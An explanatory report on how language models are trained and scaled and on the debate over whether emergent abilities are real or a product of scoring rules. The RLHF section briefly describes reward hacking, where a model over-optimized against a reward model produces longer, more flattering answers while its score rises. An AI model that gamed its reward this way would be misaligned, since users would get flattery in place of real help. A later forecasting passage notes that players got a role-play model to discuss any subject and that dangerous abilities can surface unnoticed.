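# Emergent abilities, scale, and the division of AI training into pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning

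## How is a large language model trained, and what does scaling it mean?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The network processes text as tokens, which are short words or chunks of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, often thousands of times.

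The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts in many small steps. Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training that modern models have billions to trillions of parameters. Scaling up a model means giving it more parameters, more training text or both. This increases its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

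Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the compute needed to train a model as about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token.

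Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pre-trained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10^24 operations. Pre-training took nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024.

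### Loss and perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. With invented probabilities, and counting each word as one token, it goes like this:

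| Text so far | True next token | Probability given to it | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The three logs add up to 6.908, so the loss, their average, is 2.303. Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exactly 10, the same score a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over ten candidates at every step. Lower is better for both. Because of the logarithm, doubling the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04 reduces that token's loss by 0.69, the same amount as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. Loss therefore falls as the model assigns the correct token more probability, long before that token becomes the model's most likely choice.

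A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because likely tokens can be stored in very few bits. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pre-training as training a compressor in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent. They do rank models in the same order, since one falls whenever the other does.

The test text must be held out, meaning the model never trained on it. Loss values are comparable only on the same text, and strictly only between models that split it into tokens the same way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's published loss figures for 13 of its models, which were all measured on a single fixed sample of the company's own code.

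### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and supplies most of the world knowledge, fluency and broad range of abilities that a model can draw on later. The data commonly total 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code, and Lambert estimates that labs gather and filter 10 to 20 times more than they use. The model predicts each token in the text, and the training program reduces the loss just described by adjusting the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable.

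The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 filled in George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

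Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a different mix of data. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pre-training volume, weighted towards mathematics, code, question answering and worked reasoning, followed by further training on long documents. Mid-training prepares the model for the later stages. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe it as a bridge between broad text and the narrower tasks that follow. Its boundaries are not sharp, and some researchers call it continued pre-training.

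Everything after this is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. It still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. This stage gets the model to answer a question instead of continuing it, and can also begin to teach particular skills. The datasets have grown from around 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, to about a million for Tülu 3 two years later.

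Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed answer with a score. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the data are prompts with two answers each and a label for the one that a human judge preferred. Developers use these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. The difference between two such numbers sets the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

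P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For instance, if response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Training then adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

The method suits qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. A known weakness is that the reward model only approximates what people want. If a model is trained too hard against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get longer, more flattering or worse. Many developers now get the labels from AI judges. Some skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3 using direct preference optimization.

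Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program on tasks where a program can check the result. The model is trained on problems such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests, and the reward depends on whether its output passes the check. RLVR is used to improve reasoning and, increasingly, performance on long tasks that involve tools. It provides less feedback per token than pre-training, because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single reward for all of them.

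In practice, developers repeat some of these stages. DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, the best-documented early reasoning model, went through fine-tuning on reasoning samples, a large RLVR run, a second fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and then a mixed round of reinforcement learning, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For several 2026 models, developers instead train separate specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and then train a single final model to reproduce what the specialists do.

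Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually counted as part of post-training, but people now often discuss it separately, mainly because of the amount of compute it uses. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk at Cornell University, reproduced an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The estimate comes from outside the companies and the latest quarters are projections, so the exact shares deserve little weight. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean smaller pre-training runs, because the total has grown so much.

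The direction is plausible, though, given how much work RL now involves. Lambert also showed a Microsoft AI chart of a million practice attempts from one day of training, in which the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. Olmo 3, which had a far smaller budget, still has the older proportions. Its base model took about 47 days to train and all of post-training took nine, although the developers later ran the RL stage for another 21 days on fewer processors.

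RL also does not affect pre-training loss, the measure that researchers use for pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and calls RL "the second stage of training". Two models built on the same base therefore have the same pre-training loss, but their capabilities can differ widely.

### Scaling laws

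A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues made such formulas central to the field in 2020. They trained models from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws in size, data and compute, meaning that each doubling of one of them multiplies the loss by a constant factor. For size, with data plentiful, that factor was about 0.95. The trends showed no sign of breaking across more than six orders of magnitude.

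They also concluded that most of any additional compute should go into making models bigger. By their estimate, ten times the compute was best used on a model with about 5.5 times the parameters, trained on only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

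Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice and kept the general idea. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula, which is still the standard form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, but neither reaches zero.

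On this analysis, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The team tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat the earlier Gopher across a wide range of tests. Both used the same compute, but Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with the 2020 result partly to the earlier study's training schedule, which had made short runs look less effective than they could have been, and partly to its reliance on very small models.

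Chinchilla's published constants also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366) give about 20.

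For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 before rounding the terms. At this scale, doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times the compute but lowers the loss only slightly, to about 1.94.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, so many developers go well past that ratio. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. The formula is also less reliable far from the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than those used for the fit, and its errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

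### Measuring what a model can do

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. Users care about downstream tasks, such as fixing a program or solving an equation, and performance on these must be measured in other ways.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@128 of about 0.92. Pass@1 is close to what a user experiences, while pass@128, which some researchers call coverage, is nearer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

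Test-time compute is the compute a trained model uses on a task. Generating each token takes about 2N operations, since there is no backward pass, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more compute than one that answers at once. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made test-time compute a second thing to scale. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose with both training compute and test-time compute.

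To compare models overall, this report uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Single benchmarks measure progress poorly over several years, because early models fail nearly everything on a hard one and later models get nearly everything right on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, from whatever scores exist, and placing them all on one scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixed the scale's units by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so models can be compared by the differences between their scores but not by the ratios.

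Loss and downstream scores can behave very differently as models grow. Loss is an average over many tokens, and it falls smoothly. Suppose a skill affects only one token in ten thousand, and the probability of getting that token right rises from 1% to 99%. The skill has gone from almost absent to almost perfect, but the average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005.

A model's loss can fall steadily and predictably while its score on a particular task does not improve, so the loss curve alone does not show at what size that score will start to rise, or how fast. Ettinger and colleagues met this problem when they wanted to choose training data by testing it on small, cheap models. Models of that size often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whatever the data. The researchers instead used a form of loss on the same tasks, which did vary with the data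 even in small models.

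## What are emergent abilities, and what evidence first suggested them?

An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and larger ones have, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The idea spread in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic and Google pointed out that some test scores did not follow the smooth curves of the scaling laws.

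*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022) reported that a score on a particular task could stay flat across several model sizes and then rise sharply, even though overall loss fell predictably. In three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The paper compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

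### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, and most later papers use this definition. Wei and colleagues took the general idea, that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind, from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

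Taken alone, that one-line definition covers too much. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it would include abilities that build up gradually, in the way that NBA players have basketball skills they lacked at the age of five. Wei and colleagues meant something narrower, and elsewhere in the paper they add two conditions:

- **Sharpness:** the score stays close to what random guessing would give until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above it.
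- **Unpredictability:** extrapolating from the smaller models would not have forecast the rise.

Suddenness and unpredictability don't always occur together. An ability could jump at exactly the scale someone had forecast, or it could improve steadily without anyone having thought to look for it. Whether an ability is unpredictable also depends on the prediction method. Wei and colleagues had in mind extrapolating scores from small models to large ones, and a better method might succeed where that one fails.

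### The evidence

Wei and colleagues mostly collected results other teams had already published. Their main examples came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For each task, they plotted the score against training compute, with one point per model.

Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task followed by a new question. The model has to work out what to do from the examples, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

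The paper lists the scale at which each ability first appeared, including these:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
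| Chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The listed scale is where the score first rises above chance, and a model of that size may still be far from competent. Three-digit addition is listed at 13 billion parameters, but GPT-3 still got more than 90% of the sums wrong at that size.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of subjects such as history, law and mathematics, on which random guessing scores 25%. The version of Gopher with 7.1 billion parameters scored about the same as guessing, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Wei and colleagues also counted a prompting technique as emergent if it gave no benefit until models were large enough. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It did not beat ordinary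 prompting until models were trained with about 10^23 operations.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying an architecture that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute. This is a good reason not to assume that a larger model will fail at a task because a smaller one did.

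To see how common the pattern was, two of the paper's authors sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of tests. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as staying at chance for every model. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. They acknowledged that "near-random" was a judgement call. They found no clear trend in which types of task were emergent, and arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks. The tasks that stayed at chance included sudoku and a Python programming challenge, and Wei and colleagues called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence.

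The often-repeated figure of 137 emergent abilities comes from Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It's a poor count of distinct abilities because it includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks and counts 51 MMLU subjects separately, which leaves 19 from other sources.

A bigger weakness is that so few models were tested. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ 14-fold in training compute, those of Gopher about 43-fold, and those of Chinchilla about 66-fold. A score that climbed steadily across such a gap would look the same on the chart as one that jumped. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) make this objection in *Position* and expect that models of intermediate size would show a smooth transition. Wei's answer, as they report it, is that performance can still be extrapolated much further on some tasks than on others. That seems right, but it supports the claim that emergent abilities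 are unpredictable while partly conceding the claim that they appear suddenly. The scoring method raises a separate doubt, since many of these tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

The scale at which an ability emerges is also not fixed. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team later got similar results with an 11-billion-parameter model. The scales in the table therefore depend on the particular models and training methods as much as on the abilities.

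### Three meanings of "emergence"

People use "emergent" to mean more than a sudden rise with scale. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses in the research literature. One is an ability the model was not trained for, and another, nearly the opposite, is an ability it learned from its pre-training data.

The popular idea of an ability nobody trained for is ambiguous. It could mean that nothing in the training data taught the ability. Showing this would require searching the data for anything that could have taught it, which outsiders cannot do when a company keeps its data secret. Rogers and Luccioni argue that no adequate method exists even for open data, because a "new" test question may closely resemble something in the training text. The idea could also mean only that the developers did not know what their data contained. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible chess moves,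 but the web is full of chess transcripts. The press has sometimes gone further. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* voiceover claiming that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills, which no scientific definition of emergence ever included.

Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, uses the word "emergence" differently again. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system shows emergence when it reorganises in a way that allows a new and simpler description. The reorganisation doesn't have to be sudden. A physicist could in principle follow every molecule in a liquid, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. In a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explains how the model does a task, without reference to billions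 of separate parameters.

They argue that a jump in a benchmark score is not evidence of this. A program that is missing one loop goes from useless to useful when the programmer adds it, yet nothing about the program has reorganised. They also doubt Wei and colleagues' comparison with phase transitions such as water freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" refers to a vast body of structured text, a vast number of interdependent parameters, or both.

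"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes knowledge-out from knowledge-in emergence. In a knowledge-out system, such as a crystal, complex structure comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters individually, so an impressive ability may just reflect structure learned from the training text. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has also formed a simpler internal model.

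Their discussion of OthelloGPT shows how strict their standard for emergence is. Researchers trained this small network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible but not certain case of emergence, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves.

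This is a convincing argument about what benchmark curves can prove. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci largely accept it in their 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and note that most of the 137 abilities remain untested by this standard. But the jumps still occur, and a developer whose new model can unexpectedly do something dangerous has the same problem whether or not the network has reorganised internally.

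### In-context learning as an explanation

Sheng Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that most of the abilities on the list are really one ability, in-context learning. In their view, larger models are better at it, and this makes them look as if they had acquired dozens of separate skills.

Few-shot tests cannot easily separate these, because the prompt shows the model how to do the task. Models fine-tuned on instructions need no examples, but their tuning has taught them to respond to a task description much as they would to examples. To see what remained without that help, Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, models without examples in the prompt did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and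 a grammar test with nonsense words, which Wei and colleagues had already classed as improving smoothly with scale.

Members of the same group then asked whether instruction tuning adds anything new. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) fine-tuned 90 models on instructions, starting from open base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They compared the tuned models with the original base models, which received solved examples instead. The two sets of scores were correlated across tasks, and the tuned models solved only tasks that the base models could also solve from examples. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning makes abilities easier to use, but that the pre-training data still limits which abilities a model has. A correlation in models this small can't establish this conclusion for all language models, and the researchers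 could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the pre-training data.

In-context learning involves more than repetition. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a base version of Llama 3 the "sums" 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asked for 8 + 3. It answered 12, following the examples' rule of adding one to the total. They argue that the prompt steers the model towards relevant patterns from its training data, and the model extrapolates from those. Evidence against their account would be a model that keeps solving new problems when the test rules out help from such patterns. They limit the claim to text-only models and exclude agents and models that use tools.

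Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made the 2023 experiment outdated. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. That score alone doesn't refute the explanation, since a stronger model might be better at extrapolating from more data. But o3 went through large-scale reinforcement learning, which neither experiment tested, so results from examples and instruction tuning can't show what such a model has learned.

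Even for the older models, if one general ability accounts for dozens of jumps in performance, researchers have fewer things to predict, but they still have to predict that ability. GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples surprised many of them.

### Why unpredictable abilities matter for forecasting

Bigoulaeva and colleagues take their results to mean that fears of an existential threat from such abilities are overstated. This conclusion is less reassuring because someone who wants help with an attack can also supply examples and instructions. In practice, the risk depends on what a model can do when a capable person prompts it, and on whether its developer discovers this before an attacker does.

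Ganguli and colleagues explain why a developer may not know everything a language model can do. People can type anything into the model, so a whole area of competence can go unnoticed until someone asks about it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked.

Testing also takes time. CSET notes that almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run a trial of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The trial suggested that they did not. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one, and a new prompting technique can improve a model's performance after testing is over, as chain-of-thought prompting did in mathematics.

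When an ability grows gradually, a weak version appears in an earlier model, and the developer has some time to prepare safeguards. CSET gave the example, hypothetical at the time, of a model that suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws. If the previous model had shown no sign of this ability, nobody would have had much reason to test for it before release.

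## Are the sudden jumps produced by the way ability is measured?

A scoring rule can produce a sudden jump even when the models improve smoothly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that reported emergent abilities mostly reflect scores that give no credit for nearly correct answers, and test sets too small to show what weak models can do.

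### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Take a question whose answer is L tokens long. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent of one another, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. An exact-match score gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing for any other, so it averages about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
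|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The large improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the smaller one from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55.

The average number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p), falls in a straight line as p rises. With ten tokens, each increase of 0.01 in p lowers that average by 0.1. The chance of getting every token right, p^L, instead rises faster as p increases. Its slope is L × p^(L−1), which for ten tokens is about 0.02 at p = 0.50 and 9.1 at p = 0.99.

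Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss per token falls as a power law in model size, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability of getting a token right, so p = e^(−loss), and the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is about e^(−L × loss). Suppose the loss halves with each larger model, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. For a ten-token answer, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 5.5 to 3.3, 1.8 and 1.0, while the exact-match score rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%. On a chart of exact-match scores, the first two models appear unable to do the task.

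Multiple-choice answers are often a single token, so p^L can't explain jumps there. But the usual multiple-choice score has a cut-off, because the model gets a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51, it gains the whole point at the second step. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, improves at both steps.

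Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.50 gets about one in a thousand ten-token answers right. On a test of 100 such questions, it will usually score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

### The evidence from GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tried this on the GPT-3 family, the source of the best-known examples. They tested models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped when the answer was four or five digits long. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On that measure the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more test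 questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced. They note that some of the rescored curves are still irregular, and that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also complain that the charts for the larger test sets use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. This last complaint seems misplaced, because the theory predicts a steep rise in accuracy, and the logarithmic scale is there to show that the small models' accuracy was low but not zero. A more serious weakness is that there were only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the results are weak evidence for either a smooth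 curve or a sharp one.

Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-Bench, the source of many of the original cases. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable score, but the survey found possible jumps under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. In Wei's hand-labelled list, exact match and the multiple-choice score accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities. These are also two of the most common ways to score a test, so their share would probably be high in any case. The researchers also took tasks on which the LaMDA models' multiple-choice scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear.

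The automatic part of that survey had a high threshold. It divided the total rise in a score by the typical change from one model to the next, and Berti and colleagues report that the result had to exceed 100 to count as emergence. By their calculation, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach only 8.5. The hand-labelled list does not depend on this formula, but it gave nearly the same result, with emergence under four of the 39 scores.

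Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the same networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They got similar curves with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was classified correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models.

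Chance may also account for some of the reported cases. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and about ten model families, so some combinations would probably look like jumps through luck alone. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. They also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

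### When only a fully correct answer is useful

Wei replied to this kind of criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps disappear under a softer score but denies that this makes them unimportant. He argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would help little in judging whether the model can add.

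This is right about arithmetic and most things people use computers for. For example, a program that fails its tests is a failure even if only one character is wrong. But Wei's point doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because they asked whether the models change abruptly, and Wei is describing when the models become useful. The same model family could change gradually and still become useful suddenly.

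The computer scientist Boaz Barak reaches a similar position in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches a metre. He agrees that many jumps are of this kind but doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are chains of steps that must all succeed. For such tasks, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain the jumps away describes the task itself.

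Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake fails the task, the number of steps the model can complete half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p). That gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete about ten times longer.

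They also tested whether p stays constant, and it doesn't. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. Planting mistakes in the earlier turns caused the models to make more mistakes later, but this did not happen with models that reason at length before answering.

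*h1* (2025) linked school mathematics problems into chains and found accuracy far below what the formula predicts. A model trained on single problems solved 87% of them. If its success on each problem were independent, it would have solved about 75% of chains of two, but it solved 37%. So p^L describes the general shape of the curve, but its predictions can be far from the measured accuracy, and better accuracy on single steps may not be enough to make a model good at long tasks.

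### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that p improves smoothly on the task in question, mainly because of the scaling laws. But those laws describe average loss, which can fall smoothly even if the loss on particular tokens falls abruptly at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that, within training runs, the total loss curve was smooth but the loss on some subsets of the data changed sharply. Researchers therefore have to check whether p rises smoothly on each task, using a score without a cut-off.

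Wei's post gives some early examples. When models had to transcribe English into the phonetic alphabet, even their cross-entropy loss had a large kink. Performance on other tasks jumped under scores that give partial credit, but some of these jumps are weaker evidence than they seem. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation measured by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is a sharp measure. It can give a perfect three-word translation a score of zero because the translation contains no four-word sequence.

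Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Their 12 datasets covered six kinds of task in each language: factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, school and professional exams, and mathematics word problems.

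Du and colleagues compared scores with pre-training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were the exams and the mathematics problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on those four. They therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss.

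To see whether the scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam datasets, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with the probability given to the right option and with the Brier score, where lower is better. The threshold stayed in the same place. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they explain why that improvement is misleading. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows ability, and the models did not score below that until they passed the threshold.

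They suspect that the same mistake affected the LaMDA result. The published Brier scores are so low that they infer the scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, which would look much more like emergence than the smooth curve does. The LaMDA claim depends on that inference, but the general point about the baseline is sound.

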